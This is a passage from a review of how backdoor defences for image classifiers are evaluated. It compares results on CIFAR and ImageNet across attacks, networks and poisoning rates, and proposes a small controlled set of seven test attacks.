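I-BAU's low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K is not evidence of a good defence, because the network had lost almost all its ability to classify images. Its clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. NAD's 50% attack success rate may come from networks that give the same answer for every image, which would count as a completely successful attack if that answer were the target class.

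Metasift was the only method that worked on ImageNet-1K, with almost no successful attacks and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80% depending on the network. It was among the worst on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was only 12.6% even without poisoning. The clean subset may have been too small to train on, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class. The ImageNet-1K result covers only BadNets, Blend and WaNet. AdvDoor and Narcissus did not produce a working backdoor there, so the experiments do not show whether Metasift can stop clean-label attacks at that scale.

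Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some look worse than they are. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that FT-SAM's default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. After they shortened the fine-tuning to 25 passes through the data, clean accuracy on a network backdoored with BadNets was 79.89%, and the attack succeeded 2.21% of the time. Better settings might likewise prevent some of the failures on ImageNet-1K, but a defender facing an unknown attack may not know which to choose.

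### Which attacks researchers test

According to the review's literature counts, researchers have tested defences against only a small part of the classification. Most test attacks use false labels and visible triggers that are the same for every image. BadNets and Blend are the most common. The review lists SIG, which it dates to 2021, as the newest of the five most popular, but the paper that *BackdoorBench* cites for SIG appeared in 2019.

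Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. The missing tests matter because Grond, Adap-Blend and several other attacks were designed to break an assumption that defences are known to make.

Defence papers are also inconsistent in which results they report. According to Abad and colleagues, 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% gave clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether a defence also damaged the network's performance on clean inputs. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the test attacks were.

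The large comparisons fill some of these gaps. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks, one of which was Grond, and one attack that edits weights directly. But neither they nor the BackdoorBench developers nor Abad and colleagues tested attacks that flip bits in memory or use everyday objects worn in front of a camera as triggers. For these attacks, defenders have to rely on the defences' assumptions or on small separate studies.

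### Dataset, network and poisoning rate

The axes leave out the dataset, the network and the poisoning rate, but each can determine whether a defence works. The next table lists some of the largest changes that Xu, Koffas and colleagues measured when one factor changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

| What changed | Attack and defence | Success rate after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger type: patch to blend | BadNets and Blend, BTI-DBF(U) | 13.12% to 100% |
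| Labels: true to false | Grond at a 5% rate, FT-SAM | 80.07% to 0.00% |
| Training step that spreads the backdoor | AdvDoor and false-label Grond, channel pruning | 6.13% to 100% |
| Dataset: CIFAR-10 to GTSRB | BadNets, channel pruning | 49.02% to 0.47% |
| Network: VGG16 to InceptionNeXt-Tiny | Grond, FT-SAM | 78.42% to 2.17% |
| Poisoning rate: 5% to 0.5% | False-label Grond, FT-SAM | 0.00% to 99.04% |

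These extreme cases show how much each factor can matter, but not how much it usually does. Changing the network or the poisoning rate can reverse a result as completely as changing the labels. The choice of stand-in network, on which the attacker computes the trigger, can also decide the outcome. In the network comparison, the attacker used a ResNet-18 as the stand-in. When the attacker used an InceptionNeXt-Tiny instead, Grond's success rate on InceptionNeXt-Tiny after FT-SAM was 90.14%.

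The poisoning rate also affects different defences in opposite ways. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20% increased the average attack success rate after spectral signatures from 41.4% to 95.3%, but reduced it after PDB from 34.3% to 20.7%. Part of the change may come from the mix of attacks, since Narcissus cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100.

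Chance also affects the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times with the same settings. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

### A small test set

A test set that varies one axis at a time would help to sort out these effects. BadNets is a poor starting point, because a patch with true labels hardly creates a backdoor, which rules out a fair test of the labels. A faint computed pattern like AdvDoor's works with both kinds of label. Seven attacks would cover the main comparisons:

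| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Method | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computed pattern | False | Poisoned data | Starting point |
| 2 | Patch | False | Poisoned data | Trigger type, against attack 1 |
| 3 | Warp | False | Poisoned data | Trigger type, against attack 1 |
| 4 | Computed pattern | True | Poisoned data | Labelling, against attack 1 |
| 5 | Computed pattern | False | Poisoned data and a training step that spreads the backdoor | Representation, against attack 1 |
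| 6 | Computed pattern that works on one source class | False | Poisoned data | Attacker's goal, against attack 1 |
| 7 | Patch | None | Edited weights | Injection stage, against attack 2 |

Two of the comparisons unavoidably change more than one property. Attack 5 changes the representation but also requires control of training. Attack 7 has no poisoned images and therefore no labels, and editing the weights also determines how the network stores the backdoor. Attack 3 might also require control of training, because its warp might not work through poisoned data alone.

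Each attack should be tested on at least two datasets and two networks, for example CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Testing at poisoning rates of 0.25% and 5% would show whether a defence's performance depends on the amount of poison. Attacks 4 and 6 could not reach 5% on the ImageNet subset, because they poison only one class, which makes up 0.5% of the data if the classes are equal in size. Attack 7 has no poisoning rate, and its existing version, DFBA, has not been adapted to the vision transformer.

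Training with three random seeds for each setting would produce 138 backdoored networks. Another 12 clean networks would show what each defence does when there is no backdoor. Testing ten defences on all 150 networks would take 1,500 runs, a little over half the number that Abad and colleagues completed in about 170 days of computing time.

Researchers would need to report clean accuracy and attack success before and after each defence, and exclude attacks that failed before any defence was applied. They should also put the same effort into tuning every defence. A fixed set of attacks cannot include adaptive attacks, which have to be designed around a particular defence, so each new defence would need at least one further test against an attack designed for it.
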